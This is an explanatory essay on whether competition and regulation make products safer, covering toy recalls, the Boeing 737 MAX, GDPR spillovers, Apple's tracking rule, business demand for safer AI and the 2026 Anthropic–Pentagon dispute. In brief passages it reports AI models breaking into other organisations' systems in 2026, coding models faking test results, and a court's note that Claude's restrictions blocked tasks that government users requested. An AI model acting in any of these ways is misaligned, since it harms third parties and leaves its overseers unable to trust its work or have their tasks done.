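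A manufacturer that had recalled a toy sold about 30% less of that type of toy at Christmas. This fits the theory that careless companies lose sales. But manufacturers with no recalls also sold about 25% fewer infant and preschool toys than at Christmas 2005. A general slump is unlikely to explain the drop, because book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43% in 2007. Still, the 25% figure comes from comparing sales over time, without a control group of toymakers that the scandal could not have affected.

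Parents seem to have reasoned sensibly from the little they knew. After Mattel recalled some figures of the cartoon character Dora, rivals' sales of other kinds of Dora products rose by over 40%. After another company, RC2, recalled Thomas the Tank Engine trains, rivals' sales of Thomas products fell, probably because most of those products were also painted trains. Large manufacturers could also make up some of their losses. Freedman and colleagues found that companies with recalls did better in their unaffected types of toy than companies without recalls.

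Spillovers of this kind give a company two conflicting motives. In a hypothetical industry of ten equal toymakers, each has a 4% chance of a scandal in a given year unless it pays 5 for proper testing, and one scandal costs every toymaker 25, whoever caused it. A company that tests alone reduces its own expected loss by 4% of 25, or 1, so testing isn't worth the money. If all ten test, each pays 5 and avoids an expected loss of 10. Every company would therefore vote for a rule that made all of them test, but would leave the testing to the others if there were no rule.

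This helps explain why an industry may welcome regulation even when its members have done little of what it requires on their own. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 after the toy recalls, and NBER's *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls* attributes the law to the public furor. The ten toymakers would test voluntarily if a scandal cost the culprit 150 instead of 25, because each would then save 6 by spending 5 on testing.

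How far blame spreads depends on whether buyers think competitors share the fault. Plane crashes have often had little effect even on the airline responsible. Freedman and colleagues cite Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), who found that accidents changed demand for an airline's flights little or not at all.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, in most countries for at least 20 months.

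Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and in July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. The engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres, and Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to correct this. In September 2020 the Democratic majority of the U.S. House transportation committee published a final report, which concluded that competition with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule at the expense of safety.

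Airlines also wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive. The House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. Boeing staff noted in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more training and closer certification, and the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials who set the training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

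The third problem was that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS failure in a simulator in 2012, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. It found that Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of this and did not tell the agency.

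Official inquiries disagreed about how much delegation itself was to blame. A 2019 review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly, and found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certification staff. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Department defended the delegation system as effective and doubted that certifying the MAX as a wholly new aircraft would have made it safer. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf.

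Boeing's customers were large, expert companies, and competition gave them what they had asked for: lower fuel bills, early delivery and no simulator sessions for their pilots. They could measure all of these before signing, but they could not see the weakness in MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and it was mainly passengers and crew who would die if it failed. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. The risk of such a large loss should have justified far more testing, but it could influence the designers only if someone with authority believed that the crashes might happen.

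### When competition protected buyers

Competition improved safety most where failures were frequent enough to measure. A restaurant can fail an inspection twice a year, and a laboratory can stage a crash in an afternoon that a driver may never experience. Airline passengers and toy buyers had to wait for a disaster or a recall, when the product was already in use. Boeing's customers, for example, had no published test of MCAS to consult. Tests can reveal failures before a product is sold, but only those that somebody has thought to test for.

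The ratings that changed designs were also easy for buyers to understand at a glance and came from people who did not depend on the manufacturer. Independence alone wasn't enough. County inspectors in Los Angeles had no fee to lose, but the spike in restaurant scores at 90 shows that they were lenient anyway. It helps if the tester records a measurement, such as the force on a crash-test dummy's chest, because this leaves little room for leniency. Grades for AI companies are closer to the restaurant grades than to the crash tests because they rest largely on reviewers' judgement and on what the companies disclose.

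Even a good safety rating does little when the product hurts people other than the buyer, as with car ratings for pedestrian protection. A trustworthy score for a model's wrong answers about bank fees would probably influence customers, as star ratings for occupant protection did, because those errors affect them directly. A score for the model's biological weapons safeguards would probably work like the pedestrian rating, and customers could ignore it unless a regulator set a minimum or the testers made it a condition of a high overall grade.

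## Evidence from data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, is the European Union's main privacy law. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to collect personal data. It must explain how it uses the data, and let people see it, correct it and in many cases have it deleted. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law covers companies in the EU wherever their users live, and foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It doesn't cover an American website's dealings with an American visitor.

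Writers on the Brussels effect often treat the GDPR as its clearest success, because governments outside Europe have passed similar laws and companies have applied European rules to users whom the GDPR does not protect. There is plenty of evidence that governments copied the GDPR, but companies extended its rules to other users much less than many people expected.

### Governments that copied the law

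Brazil, Japan, South Korea and several American states have used the GDPR as a model. In *Global Data Privacy*, Schwartz (2019) attributes this partly to many institutions outside Europe having come to favour the EU's ideas about data protection. The EU also regulates personal data through one general law, which is easier to copy than the separate American statutes on health records, credit reports and other kinds of data.

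Access to European data gives governments another reason to raise their data protection standards. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate. Japan obtained such a finding in 2019 after adding stricter rules, but it applied them only to data transferred from Europe and left the standard for its own citizens unchanged.

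### What websites promised Americans

In spring 2018, Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for the GDPR and applied the new versions to users everywhere. Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, examined whether other companies did the same, using weekly copies of the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Coders checked the April and October 2018 policies of 150 sites, all popular in the United States and run from outside the EU, against nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have data erased. They scored each policy separately for what it promised Europeans and what it promised Americans.

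By October, 52 of the 150 sites had policies that covered more than half of the nine items for Europeans, but only 10 did so for Americans. The average site met 3.0 items for Europeans and 1.2 for Americans. Among websites aimed at Europeans, the average rose from 1.6 items to 6.1 over the same six months, so the law clearly changed policies where it applied.

Companies separated users in Europe from users elsewhere in several ways. Amazon changed the policies on its European sites but not on its American one. Pinterest showed everybody the same text but gave only users in Europe the rights to access, correct and delete their data. In April 2018 Airbnb let any user ask for erasure, but by January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

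Facebook's worldwide policy was also less uniform than it looked. The company said it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on. Europeans had to opt in, but the feature was already on for many Americans. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook also moved its contracts with users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American company. Europe could still regulate the service Facebook gave Europeans, but it lost a legal basis for regulating how Facebook treated users in those other regions.

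Two other studies seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Contracting for Personal Data* (Davis and Marotta-Wurgler, 2019) compared what 194 websites promised American users in 2014 and in August 2018, in seven markets ranging from cloud storage to dating. According to Frankenreiter's summary, the terms that the GDPR covers had become more protective, although compliance was still fairly low and varied by industry. Something other than the GDPR could have caused the change over those four years. *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) compared companies' American and European sites and found that 75% of the companies used the same privacy policy for both.

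### Trackers on websites the law doesn't cover

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, studied what websites did rather than what they promised in their privacy policies. When a page loads, it usually contacts outside companies that supply advertising, visitor statistics, videos and other services. These companies can use the contact to track the visitor, and many also place cookies, small files that let them recognise the visitor's device later. Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and estimated how the number of outside services they used changed immediately after the GDPR took effect.

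| Website's location | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | All outside services | Services that place cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the test of the Brussels effect. The law affected websites outside its legal scope, but only slightly. These sites used about 15 outside services each, so a fall of 2.2% means about one fewer service for every three websites. The fall was also temporary. By November 2018, these sites were using more outside services than before the law took effect. Their use of cookies had returned to its earlier level by October, then fell again along with other websites' use, possibly because new versions of Safari and Firefox blocked tracking cookies.

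Because the GDPR could have influenced any website, Peukert and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. They rely instead on how closely the drop coincided with the law's start date, so their evidence is stronger for the immediate change than for later months.

### How all these studies can be right

The 75% in *Filling the Void* counts companies that used one policy for both groups, but one policy can give different rights to different people, as Pinterest's did. Equal treatment can also mean poor protection for everyone. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 sites did not favour Europeans, and at least 82 of those met fewer than half of the nine requirements for any user. Some changes to American policies had little to do with better protection. *Incomplete Contracts and Future Data Usage* (Frankenreiter, Gillis and Svirsky, 2023) found that American sites with European business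 became more likely to drop any mention of how they would change their policies later, while sites without European business moved in the opposite direction.

The studies also measured protections with different costs, which affect whether one worldwide version is cheaper than two. Suppose separate deletion procedures for Americans and Europeans cost a company $1 million a year, and deleting Americans' data on request would cost $3 million in staff time and lost advertising. The company will keep the two procedures. But if a tracker on its home page earns only $200,000 from American visitors, and a second version of the page would cost $500,000, the company will remove the tracker for everyone. In the NYU Law interview *Catching Spills*, Marotta-Wurgler said the cheaper protections were more likely to spread.

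The evidence that some protections spread is better than the evidence on why they do. Frankenreiter doubts that cost is the main explanation. If it were, large companies should be more likely to give users different rights depending on where they live, because they can more easily afford separate systems. But among the 70 American sites that strengthened their policies, the busiest were more likely to give everyone the same rights. The companies running them may have wanted good publicity, or a reputation for privacy. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler found that having an office in the EU was the strongest predictor of spread, perhaps because European staff persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously. Peukert and colleagues, however, found that it was mostly less popular websites that dropped outside services.

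Companies still treat users in the EU differently from users elsewhere. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a more recent comparison of 525 globally popular sites, which found about half as many tracker connections for users in EU countries as for users elsewhere. The average was 4.2 per site in Germany and 11.7 in California.

### How the law helped the largest supplier

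When websites cut their outside services after the GDPR, smaller suppliers tended to lose more. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU, and they were more likely to keep the biggest ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly among those that use personal data. These changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

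Peukert and colleagues found that market concentration rose by only 1.7% across their larger sample of websites worldwide. They measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of all suppliers' squared market shares. Google was responsible for the increase. About 2.6% fewer websites used its services, but its rivals lost proportionally more, so its market share rose by 0.27 percentage points from about 29.7%.

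Liability helps explain why websites kept the largest suppliers. Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility for what a supplier does with its visitors' data. A manager with no time to investigate 15 suppliers may keep the famous ones, even if a smaller one handles data more carefully.

A large company can therefore gain from a strict rule that costs it money. If an AI safety rule cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%. A market leader's support for regulation is weak evidence that it is more careful than its rivals. Losing small rivals might still make a race safer, since Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both predict more danger with more competitors. But it would leave customers with fewer alternatives if the remaining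 companies became careless.

### Whether people will pay for privacy

People often say that they value their privacy and then give it up for very little. In 2014, student organisers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered every undergraduate $100 in bitcoin. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, used the sign-up process for an experiment. They asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered a random half of the students a free pizza in return. Students could protect their friends by typing false addresses, but those offered the pizza were much less likely to do so.

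The students in the experiment disclosed their friends' email addresses, so any harm from disclosure fell on other people. Their choices therefore don't show that they placed little value on their own privacy. University email addresses are also not very private, and students might have been more careful with medical records or personal messages.

The price people put on their privacy also depends on whether they think they already have it. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler cite an experiment by Acquisti, John and Loewenstein in which more than half of the participants refused to give up privacy for an extra two dollars, but the overwhelming majority also refused to pay two dollars for more of it. A company that sells privacy as an extra will therefore find fewer buyers than the strength of people's objections to losing it would suggest.

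When the GDPR took effect, the Washington Post offered European readers a subscription without advertisements or third-party tracking for $30 a year more than its basic one, according to ITIF's *GDPR Freeloaders* (2018), a critical article from an American technology think tank. Some readers may have paid only to avoid the advertisements rather than the tracking.

Competition doesn't seem to improve terms that customers rarely read. In an earlier study of software licences, also cited in *Contracting for Personal Data*, Marotta-Wurgler found that companies in more competitive markets charged lower prices but offered licence terms of the same quality. This suggests that competition neither improved nor worsened the terms, at least in that market.

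### Apple's rule for other companies' apps

People who won't pay for privacy may still choose it when it's free and they're asked. Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency rule has required iPhone apps to ask permission before they track someone across other companies' apps and websites. Users can refuse with one tap, and in early measurements most did. In February 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, estimated that Apple's changes would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion.

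An app developer that had asked for permission on its own would have lost advertising income to competitors that didn't ask. Apple removed this disadvantage by applying the rule to every app in its store. A company that controls access to a market can thus do some of the work of a government, and it can have commercial reasons to do so. Apple sells privacy as a feature of the iPhone and also sells advertising.

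Competition authorities objected to how Apple wrote and applied the rule. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found the method neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt did not satisfy French consent law, so developers had to add their own, and users who had agreed to tracking once had to agree again, although a single refusal was enough to block it. The authority found that this hurt small publishers most, because they depend more on data from other companies. Italy's authority fined Apple about €98 million in December 2025 on similar grounds.

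In a preliminary assessment in February 2025, the German authority said that Apple had defined tracking as the use of data from different companies, so the rule did not cover Apple's use of data from its own store, accounts and devices. A company that writes a standard for its rivals can define the terms so that its own business already complies. An AI developer writing an industry safety standard could likewise set strict tests for the risks its competitors handle badly and leave out the risks it handles badly itself.

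Apple warned in October 2025 that it might have to withdraw the feature in Europe. If it did, Europeans would lose one privacy protection because of competition law rather than a drop in customer demand.

### Whether higher standards last

California passed its general privacy law in 2018, and many people expected companies to apply it across the country. In 2020 the state's voters passed an act that strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it. The legislature can amend the act only in ways that further its purpose.

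By early 2026 about twenty states had general privacy laws, most of them weaker than California's and closer to Virginia's. Virginia's 2021 law lets people opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data, but it gives them no right to sue, and companies get 30 days to correct a violation before the state's attorney general can act. A few states went further, including Maryland, whose 2024 law bans the sale of sensitive data and limits what companies may collect to what they reasonably need for the service a customer has requested.

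Petkova's *Domesticating the "Foreign" in Making Transatlantic Data Privacy Law* cites research in which strict states set off races to the top in privacy and gave federal lawmakers an opportunity to raise the standard for everyone. The American record fits this only partly. More states adopted general privacy laws, so protection rose, but Virginia's weaker model spread faster than California's strict one. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law by early 2026. Companies that wanted to avoid California's rules in other states could support Virginia's model there instead of opposing privacy laws altogether.

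In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the GDPR itself, in a package that also changed the EU's AI law. The main reason it gave was to reduce costs and make European companies more competitive. The proposal would:

- narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that has no realistic way to identify the person, even if another company could;
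- state that companies can rely on their "legitimate interest", instead of consent, to train AI on personal data, subject to safeguards;
- require companies to report a data breach to regulators only if it is likely to put people at high risk, and give them 96 hours instead of 72.

The package needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged them to reject the narrower definition. Some of the other changes would mainly reduce paperwork. But the institution that drafted the GDPR proposed the package less than eight years after that law took effect, so the rest of the world cannot rely on a large market to stay strict.

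If the EU does lower its standard, protections that spread through company policy can weaken faster than those that spread through other countries' laws. A company that gives everyone European rights because one version is cheaper can weaken them for everyone at once, and Airbnb cut back these rights without waiting for the law to change. But Brazil's privacy law will stay as it is until Brazil's legislature amends it.

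Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and loosened its version in 2025. It limited the changes partly because British companies need the European Commission's finding that the country's data protection is adequate to keep their access to European data. The Commission renewed that finding in December 2025. If the EU weakened the GDPR, Britain could weaken its own law further without losing that access.

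## Whether business customers pay for safer AI

Suppose a company's AI assistant handles a million customer chats a year, and each serious error costs the company $2,000 in refunds, staff time and lost business. If the assistant makes one such error in every 10,000 chats, the company loses $200,000 a year. A model that made one in 50,000 would cut that to $40,000, so the company would pay up to $160,000 a year for the improvement. Improving further to one in 100,000 would be worth only another $20,000, because few errors would be left to prevent.

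Now suppose the same model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of helping a stranger cause a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss to outsiders is $10,000 a year. If no law or loss of reputation would make the company pay, it will spend nothing to remove this risk. Even if a court could take everything the company owned, say $20 million, the company's expected loss would be only $20 a year.

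The company may also fail to notice that one model is better when choosing between them. In a trial of 5,000 chats, a model that makes one error in 10,000 has a 61% chance of making none, and a model five times as reliable has a 90% chance. After a year of use, the first model would have made about 100 errors and the second about 20, a clear difference, but the company would see it only if it counted errors.

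Companies have to pay for some of the errors their AI systems make. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages because its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him.

### Who invests in fewer errors

A thousand companies like the one in the example would together pay up to $160 million a year for the better model. The supplier can therefore afford far more safety training than any one customer, if it can collect enough of that money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider and several firms that build on its model and compete with each other, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. Everyone can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training data. They act in this order:

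1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do on its own version.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, which determines their prices.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the provider's fee, is

cost = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* is the extra cost of accidents before anyone adds safety data. The firm's own data is *k*, and *n* is the provider's, counting the model's basic training as 1. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the firm's task, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. With β = 1, doubling the total in brackets halves the cost of accidents.

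In Tsoy's model, competing firms generally do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Those customers raise its profit, but mostly at its rivals' expense, so they add little to the industry's total. With five firms, β = 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, the formulas give a safety level 53% above the level that would maximise total profit, provided the firms do some training of their own.

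If we also count what consumers gain from lower prices and larger sales, the best level of care for the public in this example is about 4% above what the firms choose. Even that figure leaves out harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for.

Although rivalry makes firms more careful than a cartel would be, adding more rivals can make each firm less careful. When more firms share the market, each sells less, so a saving on every sale is worth less to it. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's safety level by 17%.

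The provider may invest too little in safety. In the basic model, it pays nothing for accidents and profits from safety only through higher fees. Because it has to bargain over those fees, it gets only part of the value it creates. If it charges a flat subscription, bargains on equal terms and ρ = 0.5, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still do some training themselves. The firms then make up the shortfall at their own expense, which wastes money but doesn't cause more accidents. If customers do no safety training, as is probably true of most small businesses, the provider's shortfall does lead to more accidents.

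Tsoy finds that the provider invests more under subscriptions than when customers pay by the amount of text, as most businesses do. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nothing, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees. New fines raise investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, they mainly reduce profits and may even reduce investment.

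A legal minimum never lowers safety in this model, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Weak regulation could lower safety in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had one provider and one firm. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

The paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Its results depend on *b*, the part of the accident cost that a firm pays and can reduce. If the whole cost of a disaster falls on third parties, *b* is zero, and the formulas predict that neither the firms nor the provider will spend anything to prevent it. The model also assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful. This is reasonable for training that reduces wrong answers about bookings, but a filter against biological weapons will sometimes block a chemist's legitimate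 question.

### What buyers ask for

Companies say safety matters when they choose a model, but what they mean by it is often unclear. Willison (2024) quotes a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The most common reasons companies gave for moving to a new model were security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). These figures are too close to establish a ranking. The first answer also combines security with safety, and a company may care a lot about keeping its own data secret but little about whether the model helps a criminal. In 2025, Menlo reported that performance determined which supplier companies chose (BigDATAwire, 2025).

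Large companies usually send a possible supplier a security questionnaire. Many of the questions are about the buyer's data, such as where the supplier stores it, who can read it, and whether the supplier trains models on it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advised buyers to also ask for current test results, independent testing where available, plans for handling incidents, and an explanation of any important change to a safety commitment. If many customers asked for that explanation and acted on it, a developer that weakened a pledge would lose sales. The article doesn't report how many buyers follow this advice.

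Some buyers ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. Amazon's cloud business obtained a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. The standard requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep records. It sets no maximum error rate and no test that a model must pass, so certified suppliers can sell models that differ greatly in safety. The supplier also chooses and pays its certifier, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their pollution auditors before the experiment there.

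Competition between AI firms has spread one kind of protection quickly. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI assistants produced. Google made a similar promise in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December, although no law required it. The promises covered a risk that buyers could easily understand, because the copyright owner might sue them.

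Such promises, called indemnities, rarely cover wrong answers. Standard contracts tend to disclaim any guarantee of accuracy and to limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. If the company in the opening example pays $50,000 a year for its model, it could recover at most a quarter of the $200,000 that errors cost it, and probably nothing. A supplier confident of making only one error in 50,000 chats could offer to pay for any errors beyond that rate. The offer would let buyers tell good models from bad, much as a guarantee does for used cars.

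Insurers could have a similar influence by charging less to companies that use safer models. Many have instead tried to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks. A business without this cover has more reason to want a reliable model, but it has no insurer that might have helped it judge which models are reliable.

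A few specialist firms sell insurance against AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began to offer a policy that pays when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. An insurer has to test the model to price such a policy, so this market could produce the measurements that buyers lack. This insurance is less likely to help with catastrophes, because the losses would far exceed policy limits.

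### Does safety sell, or good code?

Anthropic presents itself as the safety-focused developer, and its share of business customers grew quickly, though the usual figures come from investors with a stake in the result. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that by mid-2025 Anthropic had 32% of business use of language models, Google had 20%, and OpenAI had 25%, down from 50% at the end of 2023. Menlo's survey covered 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and larger companies, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). By late 2025 Menlo put Anthropic's share of business spending at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%, as quoted in Briefly's *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance, Anthropic is quietly winning*.

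The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI, found nearly the reverse. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that a16z surveyed 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, and that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's.

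Each investor's survey thus ranked the company it had backed first in spending. Differences between the samples may explain much of the gap, because start-ups that build coding tools buy differently from old, large companies. a16z also cites figures from Yipit, a data provider, for about 1,000 companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. All these sources indicate that Anthropic was gaining, but none shows why.

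The timing suggests that Anthropic's rise owed much to its models' abilities. heise online's *Changing of the guard* notes that Menlo dates the rise to June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that by mid-2025 Anthropic had 42% of the market for code generation against OpenAI's 21%. If those shares and the overall ones measure the same thing, and coding made up a third of business use, Anthropic and OpenAI would each have had 27% of the rest. If coding made up more than a third, OpenAI would have led in the rest combined.

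The venture capital firm a16z found Anthropic's gains striking even when it excluded AI coding start-ups, which is some evidence against a purely technical explanation. But other companies employ programmers too, and may have chosen Anthropic for its coding ability. Safety and technical quality also overlap, because a coding model that doesn't fake its test results is both safer and more useful.

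Better evidence would come from customers choosing between equally capable models. If they preferred the developer with stronger safeguards at the same price, or paid more for its model, that would show that safety helps sell models. Records of competitive tenders could show this when the buyer scores safety separately. Researchers could also check whether Anthropic's customers stay when a rival's model becomes better at coding, and whether customers left or asked for lower prices after Anthropic and other developers changed their pledges to pause.

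The incidents in the summer of 2026, when several developers' models broke into other organisations' systems, are a poor test of whether business customers will pay for safer AI. The disclosures came so close together that customers who wanted a large supplier without such a record soon had few to choose from. Most of the victims were not the developers' customers, so the incidents did customers little direct harm.

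Counting cancelled contracts would also miss much of any customer reaction. In the Yipit figures, 85% and 55% add up to 140%, so at least 40% of the companies used both OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies could shift work between the two without cancelling anything. Detecting such shifts would require each customer's monthly use of each supplier before and after an incident, which suppliers don't normally publish. Without that data, outsiders can't tell whether any developer lost much business because of the incidents.

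### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

In the clearest case of a buyer's influence in 2026, the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) worked against a supplier's restrictions. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were already looser than its standard terms and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic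 could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address.

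Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies whose products could let an adversary sabotage military systems, if it did not agree within three days. He also mentioned a law that would instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply the model without restrictions.

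Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3.

An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. If the government had done only that, Anthropic would have lost at most the $200 million agreement. The government's measures threatened much more revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, though it had an interest in a high estimate. A preliminary injunction on March 26 limited the damage.

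The government's supporters see the dispute as being about who controls the military. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government in the appeals court, argues that a company may decline the military's business but cannot expect to become part of its systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". An official said Anthropic had proposed that the military call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits, which would be hard to accept in combat. On this view, allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the real safeguards in place, because Congress and the courts still decide what is lawful. Amodei replies that a surveillance use can be lawful merely because legislators have not yet considered it.

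### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On August 27 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public. The court found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had just considered declaring the company essential, and the day after the designation a senior official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

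The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a different view of the parallel designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against court interference in military procurement during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc's (2026) *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* reports that the majority found the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users had requested.

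On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

A final victory for Anthropic would protect suppliers from punishment, but they could still lose the sale. The California court said the department was free to choose its AI supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own lawyer also argued at a hearing in May that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs.

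### How rivals and the public responded

Other suppliers were willing to meet the department's terms. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported a week before the deadline that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. Claude was then the only model on the classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked.

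On May 1 the Defense Department announced AI agreements for its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for "lawful operational use". The Next Web concluded that the military would replace any AI company that limited how the military could use its technology.

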